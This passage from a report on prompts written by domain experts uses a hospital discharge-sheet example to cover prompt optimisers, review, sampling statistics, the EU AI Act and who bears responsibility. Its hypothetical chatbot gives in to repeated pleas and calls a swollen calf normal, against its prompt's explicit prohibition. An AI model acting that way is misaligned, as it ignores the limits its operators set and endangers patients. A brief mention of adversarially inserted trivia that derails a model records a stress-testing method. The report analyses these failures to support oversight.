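Here s₁(P) is the score of the output on the first case, and so on. A requirement can affect the result only if breaking it lowers at least one of these scores. Suppose none of the nurse's cases includes a surgeon's order that limits how far the patient may bend the hip. The prompt will then score the same with or without the line about such orders. If the score also rewards short prompts, the optimiser will select the version without that line.

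The same thing happens when the right case is in the set but the score doesn't measure the fault. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used DSPy to improve prompts for writing medical consultation templates, with an automatic grader that penalised missing elements and wordiness. Neither penalty would favour a template whose answers a doctor could gather quickly.

The model that proposes revisions may still fill in a missing requirement from general knowledge, and could easily add a warning about blood clots to the nurse's prompt. But it can't infer the ward's phone number or what a particular surgeon ordered, and a plausible guess can be wrong. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) points out that an optimiser can reword, expand and reorder a prompt but can't supply a constraint that its user never stated. Similarly, in the trial by Ma and colleagues, a prompt-improving tool never added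 a custom feature.

Optimisers are more useful when the expert lists the requirements separately, so that each can be checked. Yang and colleagues tried two standard optimisers on prompts with 19 requirements each, and the optimisers gained an average of 2.8 points on two tasks and lost 1.1 on the third. One optimiser had used a general score for how well an output followed its prompt. When the researchers replaced this with a score on every requirement, including those the prompt left out, that optimiser gained 5.8 points on average.

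An expert can also prevent the optimiser from changing some of the text. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) does this for systematic reviews, where researchers decide in advance which studies to include. GEPA can revise how the model applies the inclusion and exclusion criteria, but not the criteria themselves. The nurse could protect the prohibitions and the line about missing medication lists in the same way. However, a new sentence elsewhere, such as "use your judgement when the rules seem too strict", could still weaken a protected line.

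### Checking a machine-written prompt

Optimised prompts can run to several pages, but an expert can still find a lot by reading them. The first thing to look for is the answer to a particular case written as a general rule. GEPA's prompt for rare diseases contained a rule that if a patient had five listed features, the accepted diagnosis was one specific disease, and that the model should not rank five better-known syndromes above it. A clinician would recognise that this rule came from a single patient's case.

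Other rules sound general and need more thought. In GEPA's prompt, two raised blood markers were part of a pattern that should point strongly to one type of brittle bone disease. ACE used the same 50 cases to produce a rule that treated those markers only as supporting evidence, unless they were known to be specific to a type. Only someone who knows the disease can decide which of these software-written rules is better. A useful test is whether the expert would teach the rule to a trainee.

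Experts should also check whether the optimiser has dropped any requirements from the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that their improved optimiser sometimes did this. The nurse should compare the new prompt with the full list of requirements and test every missing one.

Reading a prompt can't show whether its wording works. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. It inserted trivia, such as that honey never spoils, into a short prompt for maths problems. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its answers with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A reader might have deleted the trivia as irrelevant, but would be unlikely to have predicted such a large drop.

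The expert should test the final prompt in the software that will use it, on cases the optimiser was not given. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* reports a warning from the DSPy team that an optimised prompt can get worse when someone copies it out of the framework. If a line looks suspicious but the expert can't say why, they can run the prompt with and without it on the same new cases.

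## Oversight and responsibility once the prompt is in use

Nurses who write discharge sheets by hand see every sheet and can spot mistakes as they write. If a group of hospitals uses a prompt written by one nurse to produce 2,000 sheets a week, that nurse's knowledge affects every one of those patients, but the nurse will never see most of the sheets. Someone has to find another way to notice the mistakes.

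### From checking outputs to setting rules

A prompt captures the nurse's knowledge earlier and in a form that other people can read. A pharmacist can read the line "Take current medicines only from the discharge medication list" and object to it before any patient gets a sheet. Nobody could inspect the habits of 40 nurses in the same way. Mistakes are also easier to fix, because one edit changes every later sheet, whereas 40 nurses would need retraining and some would forget.

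The drawback is that a mistake in one rule can repeat wherever that rule applies. Suppose nurses writing by hand made a mistake on 4% of sheets, and the prompt leads to one on 2%. The number of faulty sheets falls from 80 a week to 40. But the 80 handwritten mistakes would vary in kind and in which patients they affected, while the 40 could all be the same mistake, made for nearly everyone on a blood thinner. The hospitals are probably better off if that mistake is a missing phone number, but they may be worse off if it is recommending a dangerous drug. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so the hospitals also need to know what the mistakes are and which patients they affect.

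Authors also judge their own work. A nurse who forgot a requirement when writing the prompt will probably forget it again when grading the sheets. Authors know what they meant by an ambiguous line, so they may not notice the ambiguity. The Playlab records suggest that a prompt can get very little outside testing. In *EduWild*, authors held 741 conversations with their own chatbots, while other educators on the course held only 85, or fewer than one for every two chatbots. Some of those 85 may have taken place after release, since Xiao and colleagues count other educators' conversations at any stage. These chatbots began as a course exercise, so their authors had little reason to recruit a reviewer. A hospital has much more reason to recruit one and should do so.

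### How well professionals catch AI errors

Even a professional who reads every output can miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions this bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to make awareness of it possible, a requirement that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine.

Awareness may not be enough. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions alongside their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

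Physicians given sound suggestions averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given suggestions with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over all cases, including three without planted errors. If scores on those three cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by more than 20 points on the cases where they appeared. The physicians who saw the errors still scored much higher than they would have by accepting every wrong suggestion, so they must have rejected many.

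Participants in the trial diagnosed written cases, which is a different job from checking discharge sheets, and half of those cases had a planted error. On the wards, only one sheet in 50 might have an error. That could make reviewers less careful, since people tend to miss rare faults more often than common ones. The trial therefore weakens the case for relying on a nurse to read every sheet. It also suggests that checking a sample of sheets can miss errors, because a reviewer can read a faulty sheet and pass it.

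### What a sample of 60 can show

If 2% of the 2,000 weekly sheets are faulty, 40 patients a week receive a faulty sheet. A nurse who reads 60 sheets at random will find about one faulty sheet on average, but the chance of finding none is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. A sample with no faulty sheets is therefore weak evidence against a 2% fault rate. It is fairly good evidence against a rate of 5% or more, which would produce such a sample less than one time in 20.

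A larger sample would help, but a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears in 2% of sheets requires reading 149 sheets, which takes about five hours at two minutes each. Samples from different weeks can be combined if neither the prompt nor the model has changed. If 2% of sheets were faulty, there would be a less than 1% chance that four weekly samples contained no faulty sheets, but by the end of those four weeks 160 patients would have received one.

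These figures assume the nurse notices every fault. If the nurse notices only half, they will find none in a sample of 60 about 55% of the time.

The nurse can make much better use of the same two hours by choosing some of the sheets deliberately. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients take blood thinners, and 30 of the 40 faulty sheets go to them. A random sample of 20 sheets from that group would miss the fault less than one time in a thousand. The nurse could read those 20 and another 40 drawn at random from all the patients. The sheets drawn from all the patients are still necessary because they can reveal a fault nobody suspected, and only they give a fair estimate of the overall fault rate.

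### A monitoring procedure

The table sets out a weekly routine for the 2,000 sheets, with the main weakness of each check.

| Check | What the hospitals do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Read 40 sheets from all wards | Rare faults |
| Targeted sample | Read 20 sheets for patients at particular risk, such as those on blood thinners | Faults that nobody suspects |
| Complaints | Log every call from a patient who found the sheet confusing or wrong | Faults that patients can't recognise |
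| Second reviewer | Have someone who didn't write the prompt grade part of the sample, without seeing the first grades | Faults that both reviewers overlook |
| Planted errors | Mix a few sheets with known faults into the review pile | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Retesting | Run the full test set before changing the prompt or the model | Faults outside the test set |

Complaints are easy to collect, but receiving few of them is poor evidence that the prompt is safe. A patient will complain about a sheet they can't understand, but probably not about a clear, friendly one that wrongly recommends ibuprofen. A student whose tutoring chatbot gives away the answer has even less reason to complain. Staff who answer patients' calls are often a better source of information, because they can recognise a mistake that the caller only finds puzzling.

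A reviewer helps most if they know different things from the prompt's author. Suppose the author and the reviewer each notice 70% of faults. If they miss faults independently, together they will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they have the same training and blind spots, together they could miss nearly 30%, and the review would add almost nothing. If the author is a nurse, a pharmacist is therefore probably a better reviewer than another nurse from the same ward.

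Planted errors measure how much the reviewers miss. If they catch 14 of 20, they notice about 70% of faults of that kind, although with so few sheets the true figure could be between about 46% and 88%. A reviewer who finds faults in 1.4% of real sheets can estimate the true rate at 1.4 / 0.7, or 2%. Someone must remove the planted sheets afterwards so that none reaches a patient.

On wards where nurses still check each sheet, their corrections are another useful record. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse cases where people override an AI system, and to use patterns of disagreement to update the rules. If nurses keep crossing out the same sentence, the author should change the prompt. If they correct nothing, the reason is harder to tell, because the sheets could be excellent or nobody could be reading them.

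The hospitals also need to name one person who can withdraw the prompt, and a deputy for when that person is away. They should decide in advance when to withdraw it. If a sheet reassures a patient about a possible blood clot, they should withdraw the prompt the same day, but they can fix a misplaced heading in the next version. They can quickly go back to the previous version, but it may have the same fault, so the wards should still be able to write sheets by hand.

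### Keeping records and handling model changes

When a reviewer finds a dangerous sheet, the hospitals must find out who else received one like it. They can do this only if they stored each sheet with the prompt version and the name of the model that produced it. Even good records may not be enough when users are anonymous. Students opened the chatbots in *EduWild* through links without accounts, so the logs don't identify them. Their teachers could have corrected a fault for later students but would have had no direct way to warn those who had already seen it.

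Few people keep such records, even those who work in software. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals and found that only 11% regularly reused prompts, while 46% never did. Three respondents followed organisation-wide standards, and 34 followed no guidelines. Respondents mostly used prompts for their own work, such as writing code, where a lost prompt matters little. Still, the results suggest that a hospital can't assume its developers already have a good system for managing prompts.

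A spreadsheet is enough for a single prompt. It needs to contain the saved versions, notes on each change, the test results and the name of the person who approved each release. *PEDAL* (Kahveci, 2026) presents a more elaborate system, a platform for educators' prompts in which nobody can alter a saved version and the project leader approves changes. Protecting old versions is useful because an author who could quietly edit them could hide the cause of a past fault. However, PEDAL grades prompts entirely with a model judge, so its scores can't replace an expert's review.

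The model needs as much attention as the prompt. Some companies let customers choose a fixed, dated version of a model, and the hospitals should use one where they can. Before moving to a new version, the nurse should run the full test set on both and check for regressions. The hospitals need to start this well before the company retires the old version. If the platform can change the model without notice, the nurse can run the same ten difficult cases every week as an early warning. After any change, the count of clean weekly samples has to restart from zero.

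### When the prompt forbade it and the model did it anyway

Suppose the hospitals also let patients ask questions in a chat window, and no nurse reads the replies. The prompt contains the line "Never tell the patient that a symptom is normal." A patient with a swollen calf asks three times for reassurance. The third reply describes the swelling as a normal part of healing, so the patient stays at home with a blood clot.

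As the guardrails that failed in real classrooms show, this kind of failure is foreseeable. Four parties could have done something to prevent it.

| Party | What it controlled | When it would be most at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | The wording and the choice of test cases | If the nurse never tested repeated requests for reassurance, or found the failure and didn't report it |
| The hospitals | The decision to let patients receive replies that nobody had read, and the time available for monitoring | If they released the chatbot without asking how often the rule failed |
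| The platform | Whether the whole prompt reached the model, and which model was running | If it cut off part of the prompt or changed the model without notice |
| The model company | How reliably the model follows instructions under pressure | If it knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it |

This is a way of thinking about fault, not a statement of the law, which differs between countries. The tests for fault also differ between law, professional rules and contracts. For example, the hospitals could have broken their contract with the model company before the patient typed anything, and a nurse could face a complaint to a professional body even if a court held only the employer liable.

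### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its main duties on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A nurse who writes prompts as part of a hospital job would normally be acting for the hospital, so these duties would fall on the hospital.

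Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as marking students' work or choosing job applicants. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms could be high-risk under Annex I, depending on what the hospitals intend it to do, but one that only explains visiting hours would not be.

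Having a nurse read the replies would not change the classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Once a system is classified as high-risk, it must have human oversight.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. A careful prompt can support this oversight, for example by making the model put MEDICATION LIST MISSING where a nurse will see it, but somebody must still be able to act. The article doesn't require a person to read every output. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so reading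 samples might be enough for some systems, but it would be hard to defend for a chatbot that advises patients about possible blood clots.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would have difficulty meeting that standard if it asked a nurse to oversee 2,000 sheets a week without time for the work or the power to withdraw the prompt. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when people use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

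Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a teacher writes a system prompt that makes a general chatbot licensed by the school mark essays, and the grades count. A sentence such as "Give each essay a mark from 1 to 6" could be enough to make the school a provider, unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. A system prompt that only tells the chatbot to explain fractions probably would not. The patient chatbot could make the hospitals providers in the same way.

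The difference in workload is large. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, gives providers twelve duties, including a quality management system, a formal assessment before release and, in some cases, registration. Few schools or hospitals could do all this for a prompt that a staff member wrote in an afternoon. They should therefore have someone check the intended purpose of every new system prompt before it goes live.

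A July 2026 change to Article 25 requires the original provider to share technical documentation with the new provider, give it access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes. If the model company in the patient's case had supplied the original system and knew that its model tended to give way on a third request, it would have to tell the hospitals. But it would have no such duty if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

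However, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not protect the company. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, reports that such an exclusion is not enough if the company's examples or general positioning promote those uses. In that case, the high-risk use counts as part of the system's intended purpose from the start. The guidelines were a draft and deal with how to classify a system, so they don't directly settle when the duty to share information applies.

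As of December 2026, none of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as marking essays, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether rewriting a system prompt would count as a significant design change. A rewrite that changed the chatbot's purpose seems much more likely to count than one that made a sentence about swelling clearer.

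Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems. The same regulation softened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course on writing and testing prompts would be a sensible way to meet the duty.

The Act also doesn't determine whether the patient gets compensation, which depends mainly on national law on negligence and product liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, is due to cover products companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

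### Professional rules and companies' terms

Lawyers in the United States have more specific guidance than people in most professions. In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they remain responsible for the work they produce with it. Managers at law firms must set clear policies on using generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state makes its own binding rules.

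Its position on checking is particularly relevant to prompts. The amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. For example, if a lawyer using AI to summarise a large number of contracts has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. This comes close to accepting that a professional can test a process instead of checking every output.

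The example doesn't justify testing a prompt only once. A prompt that worked on leases may fail on employment contracts, and an earlier test is much weaker evidence after the model changes. The opinion also calls for much closer checking when the stakes are high. Suppose a lawyer's prompt told the model to cite only cases from a supplied folder, and the model invented a case. If the lawyer filed the document without looking up the citation, the instruction would be a poor defence, because it would show that the lawyer had foreseen the danger and not checked for it.

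Model companies' terms put much of the responsibility on their customers. Under OpenAI's terms, users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they rely on it or share it. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy also forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The hospitals could argue that the nurse's work on the prompt counts as such involvement. That argument is weak for a chatbot that advises individual patients about their symptoms, because the nurse knew nothing about the patient with the swollen calf.

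Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 was more explicit. For consumer-facing uses in high-risk fields, including healthcare and law, it required a qualified professional to review the content before it reached the person concerned. The hospitals would have breached it as soon as they let patients receive medical advice that no such professional had reviewed, even if every reply was correct. Companies revise these terms often, so anyone releasing a prompt needs to check the current version.

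The customer in these contracts is whoever holds the account. If the hospitals hold it, the terms bind them rather than the nurse. A nurse who built the chatbot on a personal account may be the only party that accepted the terms, which is a good reason to insist on the employer's account before colleagues or patients start using a prompt.

### Whether authorship should bring responsibility

There is a good case for holding prompt authors responsible. The nurse chose the rules and knew better than anyone else involved why a swollen calf is dangerous. A developer or manager might read the line about normal symptoms and see no reason to test it. If the author isn't responsible for such lines, perhaps nobody with the right knowledge will be. Professions also expect people who write a clinical protocol to take responsibility for it, even though others carry it out. Prohibitions in prompts are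 known to fail, so an author who relies on a single one to prevent serious harm has made a mistake that better testing would have revealed.

The main argument against holding the nurse who wrote the prompt responsible is that they have little control over the model. They can't inspect its weights, prevent an update or guarantee that it follows a rule every time. The author of a protocol can expect trained colleagues to notice when a case doesn't fit, but a patient alone with a chatbot has no such help. The nurse may also be the easiest person to blame, because their name is on the prompt. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over.

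Blame can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that only 29.8% of teachers' prompts explicitly restricted the AI's behaviour, and that none contained more than one type of restriction. If a school punished teachers whenever a restriction failed, the safest choice for them would be to write none. Teachers would also be less willing to report failures, which the school needs to hear about.

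*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* takes a middle position, dividing responsibility among developers, institutions, users and society according to the kind of influence each has. It stresses that sharing responsibility doesn't dilute it. It also notes that no prompt can guarantee a true answer or make up for deficiencies in the model or the institution. This is the most convincing of the three views, but in practice each of the four parties can assume that another is doing the checking, so they need to agree on how to divide responsibility before release.

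In the patient's case, the nurse should answer for the wording, for testing it properly and reporting the results honestly. The hospitals should answer for letting patients receive unread replies, because only they could have paid for a nurse to read them or limited the chatbot to safer questions. Suppose the nurse tested 60 conversations in which a patient kept asking for reassurance, and the rule failed in two. If the nurse reported this and a manager released the chatbot anyway, the manager accepted a failure in roughly one such conversation in 30. If the nurse did not report it, the nurse made the hospitals' decision without the authority to do so.
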